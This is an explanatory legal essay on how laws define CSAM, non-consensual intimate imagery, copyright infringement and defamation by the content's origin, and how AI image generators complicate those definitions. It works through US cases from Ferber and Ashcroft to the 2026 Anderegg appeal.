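# Harmful content defined by how it was made, and what generative AI does to those definitions

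## Ways to define a category of harmful content

Harmful content is a loose term for the images, text and recordings that laws and platform rules forbid or restrict because of the damage they do. Lawmakers defined several of its main categories by the content's history. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which older statutes call "child pornography") recorded a crime against a child. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent, and it usually began with a private photograph. An infringing copy was made by copying someone's work, and a libel came from a publisher who was at fault. Generative AI models, which create images and text on request, can produce the same content without that history, or with a history that nobody can trace. Legislators and courts then have to decide what, if anything, should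 replace that history in the definitions.

Two image files could be identical in every bit even though one is a photograph of a real scene and the other was generated and shows a scene that never took place. Nobody could tell which was which by examining the files alone. May the law still treat them differently?

### Skala's "Colour"

The best-known treatment of this question is Matthew Skala's 2004 essay *What Colour are your bits?* Skala, a computer scientist, took the word "Colour" from Paranoia, a game in which everything has a colour-coded security level. A file's Colour is anything about it that matters to a lawyer but does not show in the file itself, such as who created it, where it came from, or whether it is a copy of something else. One of Skala's friends recorded John Cage's silent composition *4'33"* by running another piece of music through a software synthesiser with the volume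 at zero. The resulting MP3 was bit-for-bit identical to a compressed file of zeros, but the friend insisted that only his version was a performance of Cage. The friend was joking, but according to Skala, lawyers reason this way seriously.

Skala argues that Colour is not a function of the bits. A function gives one answer for each input, so if legal status were a function of the file, identical files would always share it, but they can differ. A writer who copies a four-word sentence from Skala's essay needs to put it in quotation marks, but one who happens to write the same sentence independently does not. Judge Learned Hand reached the same result for copyright in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1936), where he reasoned that a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and by some magic composed it anew would be an author, not a plagiarist.

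Engineers who want to help the lawyers tend to attach a tag to the file, such as the region code on a DVD. Skala replies that a tag only simulates Colour, because it consists of more bits, which anyone can strip out or forge. *Enforcing Copyright* (2008), a *Library Journal* article he wrote with Brett Bonfield and Mary Fran Torpey, gives the example of a CD whose control bits identify it as the original. A perfect duplicate of the CD will carry the same bits. In a comment on the blog post *Lawyers vs. Computer Scientists*, Andrew Lazarus objected that an object can carry its own history, and that checksums and public keys might make such a history more reliable than the ordinary kind. Another commenter answered that a thief can edit a song's metadata to name himself as its author, and no court would defer to the file. Lazarus's objection has some force, because a cryptographic signature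 can show that a file has not changed since somebody signed it, but the signer could still have lied.

The *Library Journal* article also reports a more basic criticism from an anonymous commentator at Yale Law School's LawMeme site, who argued that the law is about people and their dealings with each other, and only incidentally about files. In principle, then, a court may treat the two files differently because it judges what somebody did, and the photographer and the user of the generator did different things. Whether it should treat them differently depends on the reason for the ban.

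Skala noticed that his own position is awkward, because in copyright disputes he argues that Colour does not exist and that the origin of the bits makes no difference, yet he thinks origin should decide the matter for child abuse images, in particular whether a real child was involved in making them. His opponents on that subject take the Colour-blind view that the existence of such an image is dangerous, wherever it came from. So hardly anyone seems to be for or against historical definitions in every case. Whether people care about an image's origin depends on whether they think the wrong lies in the abuse of the child or in what the picture does to its viewers.

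### Five kinds of definition

Section 2256(8) of Title 18 of the US Code defines a single category of harmful content in three ways. It covers a sexually explicit image if its production "involves the use of a minor", if it is a digital image "indistinguishable from" one of a minor, or if someone has created or altered it so that an "identifiable minor" appears in it.

The clause on the use of a minor is a *production-based definition*, meaning that it depends on how the content was made. Whoever applies it has to establish a past event, and the picture is only one piece of evidence. This may be easy if the police know who the child is. If they don't, the prosecutor may have little besides the picture to prove that a real child was involved.

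A definition that uses the phrase "indistinguishable from" is an *output-based definition*, one that a person can apply by looking at the content alone. Identical files always get identical answers, and a platform moderator can apply the test without knowing how an upload was made. The difficulty is in the wording, because someone has to decide how close the resemblance must be and from whose perspective. Some tests only appear to be output-based, such as the one for obscenity, the US category of sexual material that lacks First Amendment protection. It depends on community standards, patent offensiveness and whether the work has serious value. As Mai, Heine and colleagues point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), those criteria require a judgment about context, so nobody can apply them by looking at an image alone.

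A *victim-based definition*, such as one that refers to an "identifiable minor", requires that making or spreading the content wronged a particular real person. NCII laws work the same way for adults. To apply such a definition, someone must match the picture to a person and, if that person is an adult, find out whether they consented. Mai and colleagues report that existing guidance does not specify how similar a generated image must be to its target. Automated comparison is an unreliable substitute for human matching. In one study that Mai and colleagues review, researchers linked synthetic faces to real faces in the training data of all six systems examined, but human inspection showed that some of the matches contained no visible face.

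An *intent-based definition* depends on what the maker, sharer or toolmaker meant to do. For example, a 2025 Texas statute prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM. Evidence of intent is mostly found outside the content, in prompts, file names and advertisements. Mai and colleagues imagine investigators who seize a device where the only useful evidence is an image generator. The investigators may be able to show what the program can do, but this would not establish what its owner meant to use it for.

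Last, an *effect-based definition* identifies content by the harm it causes or is likely to cause. An example is a rule against false medical advice that is likely to lead people to poison themselves. Simon Chesterman, who surveys 151 national laws on false information in *Lawful but Awful* (2025), argues that the problem is usually the effect of information and seldom the information itself. He recalls a campaign by Singapore's Media Literacy Council that listed satire as an example of fake news, which the council then had to correct. A test of falsity alone will catch satire, because satire is false on its face. An effect-based test avoids that mistake but is harder to apply, because it requires measuring or predicting consequences, often before any have occurred.

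Most laws combine these kinds of definition, and the field's terminology mixes them too. The appendix to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) lists at least seven competing names for synthetic intimate imagery. Some writers choose a name to show what material it covers, while others want to emphasize the maker's purpose or the use of AI.

### Records and depictions

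A *record* is an image caused by the event it shows, because light from the scene reached the film or sensor. A *depiction* can show an event that never happened. For example, in the 13th century BCE Ramesses the Great decorated Egyptian temples with images of himself winning the battle of Kadesh, which Chesterman describes as a stalemate at best.

When cameras were the only cheap way to get photographic detail, a lifelike picture was good evidence that a real event had been recorded. Retouchers and special-effects studios produced exceptions, but defining harmful content by the events recorded would have covered nearly the same images as defining it by appearance, so legislators had little reason to choose carefully between the two. Generative AI can make lifelike images without recording an event, so the two definitions no longer cover nearly the same images. It also produces mixed cases,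 such as a face swap, which starts from a record of a real person and ends as a depiction of something that person never did. Complete synthesis, as Mai and colleagues note, may involve no real individual.

Even a true record leaves out some facts that matter. Skala gives the example of a photograph of two people having sex. Viewers can't tell from it whether the people consented to the sex, let alone to the photograph.

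Before generative AI, the core of each category rested on something that had really happened:

| Category | Historical element | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM | A real child suffered abuse in the making of the image | Production-based |
| NCII | Someone recorded a real private act or body, and someone shared the recording without consent | Production-based and victim-based |
| Copyright infringement | Someone with access to a protected work copied from it | Production-based, with a comparison of the two works |
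| Defamation | A publisher at fault spread a false statement about a real person | Victim-based, with elements of fault and of harm to reputation |

The copyright entry follows *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026), which explains that liability requires both access to the original and substantial similarity to its protected parts. Similarity alone is not enough, so Hand's imaginary poet is not liable. The CSAM entry gives only the core case. The "indistinguishable" clause in US law and the English term "pseudo-photograph", which means an image that appears to be a photograph however it was made, both predate today's image generators.

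### Why a generated image usually has no single source

A generative model is a large set of numbers called weights. During training, a developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting its *training data*, which for an image generator is typically a huge collection of captioned pictures. Many image generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from pictures. They make a new picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The user's *prompt*, a written request, steers the process. Because the starting noise varies, one prompt can yield many different pictures. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples to specialise a general model. One common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), produces a small add-on file that people can share separately from the model it modifies.

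The weights do not store the training pictures the way a folder does. Lemley and Cooper, in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), stress that even the people who build a model typically cannot say which pieces of information it has retained or where. They quote a 2022 boast by Emad Mostaque, then head of the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, that it had compressed 2 billion images, or a hundred terabytes, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, compared with an average of about 50,000 in the original collection, so the file can contain copies of only a small fraction of the images.

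*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) describes the new pictures these models generate as mosaics of small patches from different training images. In its simplest example, the training set is one all-black picture and one all-white picture. An idealised model that considers only three-by-three blocks of pixels can generate an enormous number of black-and-white patterns from them. Each pattern is consistent with the training pictures block by block, but most resemble neither picture as a whole.

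Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, ran an experiment close to the test of the two files. They trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 celebrity photographs and had both generate faces from the same noise. In the earlier part of training, the models produced nearly identical faces. With further training, their outputs diverged and each model began to copy its own set. The nearly identical faces from the earlier phase therefore had different histories, and neither set of photographs was needed to produce them.

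Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, measured how much a generated image depends on each source in the training data. They built each generator out of many smaller models so that they could switch off every model trained on a given source and regenerate the image from the same noise. The larger the training set, the less any single removal changed the result. In a test with black-and-white images of handwritten digits, 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed exactly the same whichever source they removed. A training image that closely resembled an output often had no noticeable effect on it. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, draw the corresponding distinction for copyright between an output that resembles a work and one that relies on it.

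The model in the digit experiment differs greatly from a commercial image generator, and Dai and Gifford removed only one source at a time. Larger groups of training data can have a detectable effect on outputs. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, had some success in tracing Stable Diffusion's outputs to a body of work in a particular artistic style. A model can also reproduce a training example nearly exactly, which is called *memorisation*, but this appears to be uncommon in image models. Mai and colleagues cite a search of 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated training images that found 109 near copies.

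### Absent history and untraceable history

Generated content can fall outside a historical definition because the event that the definition requires never happened. A fully synthetic image that shows no identifiable real person may involve no abused child and no private act, in which case better evidence cannot bring it within the definition. The Congressional Research Service's report *Child Pornography* records that the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on such pictures in 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, to the extent that it covered pictures produced without actual minors. Legislators have to ask whether their reasons for the ban still apply without the event and, if so, find another basis for the definition.

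The element can also be present but *untraceable*. A developer may have trained a model on a photographer's work, or a picture may record a real crime, with no evidence left to prove it in court. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the origins of most large training collections as thinly documented. Common Crawl, the web archive behind much of the public training data for language models, does not filter for copyright status or personal information. Researchers can test whether a model was trained on a particular image, but Mai and colleagues find that these tests do not consistently reach the very low false-positive rates that legal use would require, although they do better on small fine-tuned models. In these cases the original reason for the law still applies, but the element is hard to prove. Possible remedies are therefore duties to keep records, technical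 means of tracing files, and rules about who bears the burden of proof.

Generative AI can make lifelike pictures of events that never happened, which makes it harder to establish how other pictures were made. A defendant who has a real picture can claim that it is synthetic, and the prosecutor then has to prove that it is real, when the picture alone used to be enough evidence. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) observes that doubt about a picture's origin also shifts part of the burden of evidence onto victims of intimate imagery, who may need to prove that a picture is false. English law on sharing intimate images covers both real and synthetic images, so victims do not have to prove this.

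## Child abuse imagery defined by the abuse of a real child

In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from banning most pictures because of their content, so a legislature that wants to ban one kind of picture has to show why it should be an exception. In 1982 the Supreme Court accepted an exception for sexual images of children, mainly because of the harm to the children used to make them. In 2002 it refused to extend the exception to pictures made without a child. In August 2026 a federal appeals court had to apply those decisions to the case of a man accused of making such pictures with Stable Diffusion.

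### Obscenity and the home

Obscenity was already an exception. The Court defined it in *Miller v. California* (1973) by community standards, patent offensiveness and a lack of serious value, none of which concerns how the work was made.

The government can punish people for selling obscene material, but the Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that it cannot punish someone merely for having it at home. Police had found three reels of obscene film in the defendant's house. Georgia argued that it had the right to protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity, and the Court answered that a state has "no business telling a man" what to read or watch alone in his own house. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), which reproduces the appeals court's opinion on the Stable Diffusion case, quotes a footnote in *Stanley* in which the Court wrote that there might be "compelling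 reasons" to ban the private possession of certain other materials.

### The five reasons in *Ferber*

*New York v. Ferber* began when a bookstore owner sold two films of young boys to an undercover police officer. New York's highest court threw out his conviction because the state's law was not limited to obscene works, so it could have covered medical and educational books. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision and made child pornography a separate category of unprotected speech, whether or not it is obscene.

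The official summary of the Supreme Court's *New York v. Ferber* (1982) lists five reasons for the decision. It describes the second as the inadequacy of the *Miller* test, while the 2026 appeals court described it as the close connection between distributing the images and abusing the child. *Miller* is inadequate because it does not take that connection into account, so the table combines the two descriptions.

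| Reason | Does it need a real child? |
|---|---|
| Using children as subjects of sexual material harms their physical, emotional and mental health | Yes, because the harm is to the child who took part |
| The material is a permanent record of what happened to the child, and circulating it adds to the harm, which the obscenity test ignores | Yes, and it must be the child in the picture |
| Advertising and selling the material gives people a financial motive to produce more, and producing it is a crime | Yes, although it may be a different child, whom someone abuses later to meet the demand |
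| The material has very little value | No |
| Treating it as a separate unprotected category is consistent with earlier decisions | Indirectly, because the Court justified the category by the welfare of the children used in production |

Only the reason about low value clearly applies to a picture of a child who never existed, and it can't support a ban by itself because the First Amendment protects plenty of worthless speech. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) gives the opposite example of a journalist's photograph of a soldier sexually abusing a child in a war zone. The photograph could have serious value, and so not be obscene, but it would still record a crime against that child.

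### Why *Stanley* did not protect Osborne

After *Ferber*, the trade largely moved underground, according to *Virtual Vice* (Wilder, 2024), and states began to punish possession as well as sale. Ohio police found four photographs in the home of Clarence Osborne, who argued that *Stanley* protected him. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), reasoning that Georgia had tried in *Stanley* to control a man's thoughts, whereas Ohio aimed to protect the children in the pictures and destroy the market for exploiting them. The Court upheld the ban on possession but reversed Osborne's conviction and sent the case back, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

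The Court gave three reasons for letting the state punish possession in the home. Punishment should reduce demand and therefore production. It should also encourage owners to destroy the images, which are a lasting record of the abuse. Finally, the Court cited evidence that abusers showed such images to other children to persuade them to take part in sexual activity.

The argument about records applies only if the picture shows a real child, and the argument about demand applies only if producers would otherwise abuse real children. The argument about persuading other children does not obviously depend on the picture showing a real child, since a convincing fabrication might persuade them just as well. If the Court had treated that argument as sufficient on its own, *Osborne* could have supported a ban on fully synthetic images, but twelve years later the Court decided that the argument was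 not sufficient.

### The ban that *Ashcroft* struck down

Until 1996 the federal definition covered only images made with actual minors. Wilder quotes Kevin Di Gregory, a Justice Department official who warned at a 1996 Senate hearing that soon nobody would need to molest a child to produce child pornography. Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act, which extended the ban to any sexually explicit picture that showed or appeared to show a minor. The definition now depended largely on what an image showed rather than how it was made.

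The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, challenged the law. According to *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, the new wording covered adult actors who looked like children as well as computer-generated images, and it threatened mainstream films such as *Traffic* and *American Beauty*. In 2002 Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, held that the law was overbroad, meaning that in banning unprotected speech it also banned or discouraged a substantial amount of protected speech.

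The majority held that *Ferber* did not apply. New York's law targeted how the work was produced, and its justification was the harm to the children involved. The "virtual" images covered by the 1996 law, by contrast, were speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". Wilder points out that the government did not argue in its briefs that virtual images directly harmed a child. It relied on four indirect harms, and the Court rejected each of them.

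The government first argued that an abuser could use virtual images to groom children. The Court replied that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults just because children might see it. This is a good objection to a general ban, because the law can punish an adult who shows the picture to a child without punishing everyone else who has it. The reply is harder to reconcile with *Osborne*, which had cited the same danger in support of a ban. The majority resolved this by reading *Osborne* as a decision about the children in the photographs.

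The government also argued that virtual images encouraged paedophiles to commit abuse. The Court held that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify banning speech, and that the government had shown only a "remote connection" between the images and any abuse. The ruling left open whether stronger evidence of a connection could support a ban.

The *market* argument was that real and virtual images were part of one trade, so the government could not eliminate the real ones while virtual ones remained legal. The Court found this implausible. It reasoned that if the two were interchangeable, the legal images would drive out the illegal ones, because few pornographers would risk prosecution for abusing a child when a computer image would do. That prediction could be wrong, since some buyers may insist on real images or collect both kinds. Pfefferkorn cites a 2023 BBC report about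 a picture-sharing site with generated abuse images, where users also linked to photographs of real abuse or offered to provide them. This is evidence that the two kinds of image circulate together, but it doesn't establish whether generated images increase or reduce demand for real ones.

Lastly, the government argued that if virtual images became realistic enough, cases involving real ones would be harder to prove, because defendants could claim that no child was involved. Kennedy answered that banning protected speech in order to ban unprotected speech "turns the First Amendment upside down".

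Two justices doubted that this answer would last. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result in 2002, but he wrote that technology might eventually make it impossible to prove that certain images showed real children. In that case, he thought, the government might well have a compelling interest in regulating some narrow category of otherwise lawful speech. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, expected "rapidly advancing technology" to soon make the ban on real images nearly unenforceable. Both worried that tolerating fabricated pictures could make it impossible to protect the children in real ones, a concern that doesn't depend on fabricated pictures being harmful in themselves.

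Congress responded in 2003 with a revised definition and a separate obscenity statute, Section 1466A, which applies even if the minor depicted does not exist. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court repeated that the child-protection reason for restricting speech does not apply to material made without children. Pfefferkorn found no court opinion on whether the revised definition was constitutional, and suggested that virtual images may for years have been too unrealistic to meet it.

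### The prosecution of Steven Anderegg

In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) sets out the government's account. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-generated abuse images to a minor's account. Investigators traced the sender's account to Steven Anderegg, whose résumé described him as a software engineer with experience of AI models, and searched his home and devices. They allege that he used Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to produce hundreds of realistic images. Prosecutors charged him with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring such material to a child under sixteen, and possessing at least one such image.

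The government conceded that the images in the charges against Anderegg did not depict an actual child and that it could not link them to one. It therefore relied on the 2003 obscenity statute, which does not require a real victim. Even perfect evidence about how Anderegg made the images would not have identified a child who took part.

The trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession count and kept the other three. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. On August 25, 2026, all three judges on the panel agreed with Peterson. Their decision covers the statute only as applied to Anderegg's possession of obscene virtual images at home.

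The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet, so the charge involved interstate commerce, which Congress may regulate. In the full opinion on Law.co, the court replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The interstate element gave Congress the power to pass the law, but it did not make the conduct wrong. The government had also admitted at oral argument that it would rely only on possession in the home to prove this count.

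It also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene material about adults, citing a sentence in *Williams* that contrasts child pornography with "obscene material involving adults". The judges read that sentence as referring to the Supreme Court's long-standing distinction between CSAM and obscenity in general, not as limiting *Stanley*. In their view, *Stanley* had depended on where the films were rather than what they showed.

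The court then had to decide whether there were compelling reasons, like those in *Osborne*, to override the right to possess obscene material at home. The government cited grooming, the normalisation of abuse, the market for real images and the difficulty of proof. The judges compared its brief with the one it had filed in *Ashcroft* and found the same arguments. In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court had invited the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the government had brought nothing new. The judges had "some misgivings" about the result, but a lower court must follow the Supreme Court even when technology has changed.

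This last step is open to question because the ban in *Ashcroft* covered non-obscene speech, which the First Amendment protects, while Anderegg's images were allegedly obscene and so unprotected. Kennedy's principle that the government may not suppress lawful speech to reach unlawful speech therefore doesn't fully apply. The Seventh Circuit's reasoning works because *Stanley* protects private possession even when the material itself is unprotected, and because the government defended the ban with reasons the Supreme Court had already found too weak in *Ashcroft*. But a court could reasonably think that a reason too weak to justify banning the film *American Beauty* might be strong enough to justify banning obscenity.

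In 2024 Pfefferkorn described *Ashcroft* as irrelevant to the obscenity statute, because obscene images are unprotected whether or not a child was involved. That may still be true of distribution, but in the Seventh Circuit it is no longer true of possession at home. The distinction could matter more often as prosecutors turn to obscenity law. In *The Myth Revisited*, Kinsley (2026) examines prosecutions from 2015 to 2025 and finds that federal authorities now use obscenity statutes mainly to supplement child pornography cases.

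The table below roughly summarizes the law in the Seventh Circuit after *Anderegg*. It leaves out altered pictures of identifiable children, which raise a separate question about harm to the person shown.

| Image | Possession at home | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Made by abusing a real child, obscene or not | The government may ban it under *Osborne* | The government may ban it under *Ferber* |
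| No real child involved, obscene | *Stanley* protects it, according to *Anderegg* | The government may ban it as obscenity |
| No real child involved, not obscene | Protected under *Ashcroft* | Protected under *Ashcroft* |

Anderegg still faces the counts for production, distribution and transfer to a minor. The transfer count covers the conduct behind concerns about grooming, without banning private possession. The production count is stranger, because the government is prosecuting Anderegg for making images he had a constitutional right to possess if he kept them at home. The appeal concerned only possession, so the Seventh Circuit did not have to decide whether the Constitution allows this.

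Lee also wrote a concurring opinion, which Judge Kolar joined but Judge Pryor did not. In it, Lee asks the Supreme Court for guidance "if an appropriate case should arise". Lee quotes Thomas's and O'Connor's warnings and cites the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports of suspected CSAM. The center says that such images use up police resources and make it harder to identify real victims, even when they show no real child. Still, Lee considers the record in this case insufficient to resolve these issues.

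*7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicted that the case would probably reach the Supreme Court. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report that the government had asked for a rehearing or for Supreme Court review. The usual 90-day period for seeking that review ended on November 23, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days.

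### Training on real abuse images

The most promising argument for bringing generated images back within *Ferber* and *Osborne* relies on the real children in the training data. If a model learned from records of abuse, its output may owe its existence to a crime, even though the child depicted is imaginary.

Pfefferkorn argues that training a model on photographs of abuse might bring its images under the federal definition, which covers an image whose production "involves the use of a minor". Such training also raises both of the main concerns in *Ferber*. It requires someone to keep and circulate the photographs, which harms the children in them again, and a trade in real abuse images as training material could give people a financial motive to produce more. Pfefferkorn concludes that a court would probably allow a ban on images from models trained this way, but that a non-obscene image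 would remain protected if it showed no identifiable child and came from a model trained without abuse photographs.

Lee's concurrence quotes a 2026 law review article by Benjamin Sobel, which reports that researchers had found "hundreds of CSAM images" in a major dataset used to train image generators. Lee suggests that demand for generated images might therefore affect demand for the real images that models can train on, which would raise the concerns in *Osborne* again. The government did not make this argument in the appeal.

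By itself, the finding falls well short of what *Osborne* would require. A prosecutor would first have to connect the dataset to the particular model that the defendant used. Image generators come in many versions, and users can add components from other sources, so contamination in one major dataset would not show how every model was made.

The prosecutor would then have to show that the output depended on the abuse images. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, a response from the child-protection group PACT, argues that such material "is not created in a vacuum" because the model depends on the images from which it learned. But a model depends on its training images in general for everything it generates, including landscapes, so this doesn't show that a particular picture depended on records of abuse. Mostaque gave a figure of 2 billion images for Stable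 Diffusion. In a collection of that size, a thousand abuse images would be one in two million. Dai and Gifford's small-scale experiments suggest that removing any single source from such a collection would change little, though removing a whole group might change more. A generator can also combine things it learned from different pictures, so its ability to produce an abuse image doesn't prove that it trained on one.

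Possessing the output would also have to be connected to harm to a real child. *Osborne* allowed Ohio to punish possession partly because owners would then destroy records of abuse. Destroying a generated picture leaves the original photographs in the dataset. The need to destroy such records is therefore a strong reason to remove the photographs and punish people who knowingly keep them, but a weaker reason to punish someone for the output.

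Evidence for the market argument would have to show that demand for generated images leads people to seek out, buy or produce real ones for training. The presence of abuse images in a dataset is not evidence of this, because its builders may have collected them by accident, and the abuse need not have been committed to supply the dataset. A defendant's knowledge would also matter, since the federal offences require that people act knowingly, and someone who downloads a general-purpose model may not know what was in its training data.

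The argument is much stronger for models deliberately fine-tuned on abuse images. Pfefferkorn reports some evidence that members of communities that trade CSAM have done this, sometimes using photographs of known victims. The person who trained the model chose the photographs, the output is more likely to depend on them, and using a known victim's image continues the original wrong. If such groups also request new photographs to improve their models, that would be close to the market in *Osborne*. Seized training files and messages between the people who exchanged them could provide the evidence missing in *Anderegg*.

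Even if this argument succeeds, a definition based on training data could treat identical images differently. Favero and colleagues trained two models on entirely different photographs, and the models produced nearly identical faces. If two models likewise produced the same abuse image, but only one had been trained on real abuse, nobody could tell the two images apart without the models' records. Someone who considers the picture harmful whatever its source will find the different treatment unsatisfactory, while someone who agrees with *Ferber* will find it justified, because only one of the models used a child's abuse.

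### Should the Court reconsider?

Some critics think *Ashcroft* misread the earlier cases. Liu argues that *Ferber* also treated preventing indirect harm to children as a compelling interest, so a ban need not depend on harm to the child in the picture. The argument about financial motive gives Liu some support, because a sale can lead to the later abuse of a different child. But that argument assumes that producers meet the demand by abusing children. If they can meet it with software, anyone making the argument has to show why the sale still puts a child at risk.

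Others accept that the decision may have made sense in 2002 but argue that its factual assumptions are out of date. Wilder wants the Court to recognise that virtual images are linked to child sexual abuse strongly enough to justify a ban. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, writes that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at its present scale, and that its reasons at least deserve reconsideration. This argument is most convincing for the difficulty of proof, which the change in technology directly affects. It is less convincing for grooming and encouragement. More realistic pictures might make those dangers worse, but the Court in *Ashcroft* asked for evidence of a close connection to abuse, and realism alone doesn't provide it.

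Hessick would keep the production-based definition and make it stricter. An image would count as child pornography for constitutional purposes only if someone sexually exploited or abused a child in creating it. Harm to a child's privacy or reputation from the image's circulation would not be enough, so many altered pictures of real children would fall outside the category too. This would set a clear limit on prosecutions, but a child whose classmates circulate a fabricated sexual picture of her would need protection from some other law. Hessick's test would not necessarily exclude the training-data argument, since a court would have to decide whether "creating" an image includes training the model that generated it.

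FIRE defends *Ashcroft* on the different ground that broad laws against online exploitation can also censor lawful speech. The wording of the 1996 law, for example, threatened films that nobody regards as abuse material. But a law limited to obscene images would not threaten those films in the same way, since a work with serious artistic value is not obscene.

This suggests a smaller change than overruling *Ashcroft*. The Supreme Court could hold that *Stanley*'s protection for obscenity at home does not cover obscene images of children, real or not, and leave *Ashcroft*'s protection for non-obscene works in place. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) argues that *Anderegg* shows the need for the Court to clarify both obscenity and child pornography law. The Court would still have to explain why the state may punish a man for keeping a private picture that involved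 no real child. If it says the picture corrupts him, it accepts the argument it rejected in *Stanley*. If it says prosecutors can no longer prove which pictures are real, it adopts Thomas's suggestion from 2002, and the government will need evidence that guilty people are escaping conviction.

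## Child abuse imagery defined by what the picture shows

Legislators in the United States and Britain have tried four ways to ban sexual pictures of children without requiring prosecutors to prove that anyone abused a child to make them. They have banned sexual pictures of identifiable children, sexual pictures that look like photographs, sexual images of children in any style, and obscene images of children, whether or not the children exist.

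### Altered pictures of identifiable children

Section 2256(8)(C) of the federal code covers pictures "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. It mainly targets morphed images, which are innocent pictures of real people altered to look sexual. Prosecutors have to show that the child is recognisable as an actual person, but don't have to establish who the child is.

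The clause dates from 1996. The challengers in *Ashcroft* did not contest it, so the Supreme Court did not rule on it. The Court did remark that morphed images "implicate the interests of real children" and so resemble the material in *Ferber* more than fully virtual pictures do. *Do You Know It When You See It?* (Gray, 2021) found that several federal appeals courts had considered the ban and none had struck it down, though their reasons differed.

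In *United States v. Bach* (2005), the defendant had put an identifiable child's face on the nude body of another child. The Eighth Circuit reasoned that the image was a "lasting record" of the first child seemingly taking part, and that every display of it would victimise that child again. The court also gave weight to the fact that the body was a real minor's, so part of the picture recorded a crime. That reason did not apply in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), where the body was an adult's, and the same court declined to put the image wholly outside the First Amendment. It still upheld the ban, because circulating the image harmed the child and the ban therefore survived strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

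The Second Circuit in 2011 and the Fifth Circuit in 2020 went further and held that morphed images of children are unprotected speech. The Fifth Circuit considered the damage to a child's reputation and emotional health sufficient, even without any underlying abuse. The difference could matter to a defendant who never showed the picture to anyone. Under strict scrutiny he can argue that punishing him does not serve the government's interest, but he has far fewer arguments if the image is unprotected.

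*Doe v. Boland* (2012) applied the ban to a man who had no sexual purpose. Boland, a lawyer and technology expert, altered innocent pictures of real children to make exhibits for defendants in child pornography cases. He wanted to show how hard it is to tell whether an image is real. The children's parents sued him, and the Sixth Circuit rejected his First Amendment defence. The court thought the images had little expressive value and could haunt the children for years even if they never saw them.

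The New Hampshire Supreme Court disagreed about private possession in *State v. Zidel* (2008). It reversed a man's conviction for possessing morphed images, reasoning that distributing them would affect the children shown but that merely keeping them did not, since the children were unaware of them. Courts in California and Florida acquitted defendants on narrower grounds, reading their states' statutes to require that a child actually take part in the sexual conduct. If the body in a morphed image is an adult's, the common objection that the image records no abuse is correct, but the child may still have been wronged by the use of their likeness.

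*The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (2025), a student note in the *Alabama Law Review*, defends a version of that view. It argues that the harm lies in treating a real child as an object for sexual gratification, which violates the child's dignity whether or not anyone believes the picture, circulates it or tells the child. This would explain why courts uphold convictions when none of the usual harms has occurred. The note concedes that prosecuting a man for a picture he kept to himself may reveal it to the child and to a jury. Its argument also applies equally to a private pencil sketch, and punishing someone for that would come close to controlling private thoughts, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Stanley*.

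How well made the picture has to be also depends on the theory of harm. A crude collage that nobody would take for a photograph does little damage to reputation, but the maker's skill is irrelevant if the concern is dignity. There is little case law on whether "appears" requires a convincing picture, but in 2021 an Illinois appeals court upheld a conviction for collages made with cut-out pictures of children's faces.

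### Pictures that look like photographs

Section 2256(8)(B) covers a digital image that "is, or is indistinguishable from," one of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. An image is indistinguishable if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it showed an actual minor. A separate clause excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Congress adopted this wording in 2003 to replace "appears to be", which the Court had struck down the year before in *Ashcroft*. Justice O'Connor's opinion in that case had suggested reading the old phrase in almost the same way.

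The clause looks output-based, but a defendant can avoid conviction by proving that no actual minor was used to produce the picture. In effect, the law presumes from a picture's appearance that a real child was involved and leaves the defendant to disprove it. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) quotes the Senate report that explained this design. The committee believed that fully virtual pictures were "prohibitively expensive" to make and would remain so for the foreseeable future. The presumption would then rarely be wrong, because nearly every lifelike picture would show a real child, but image generators have made it much less reliable.

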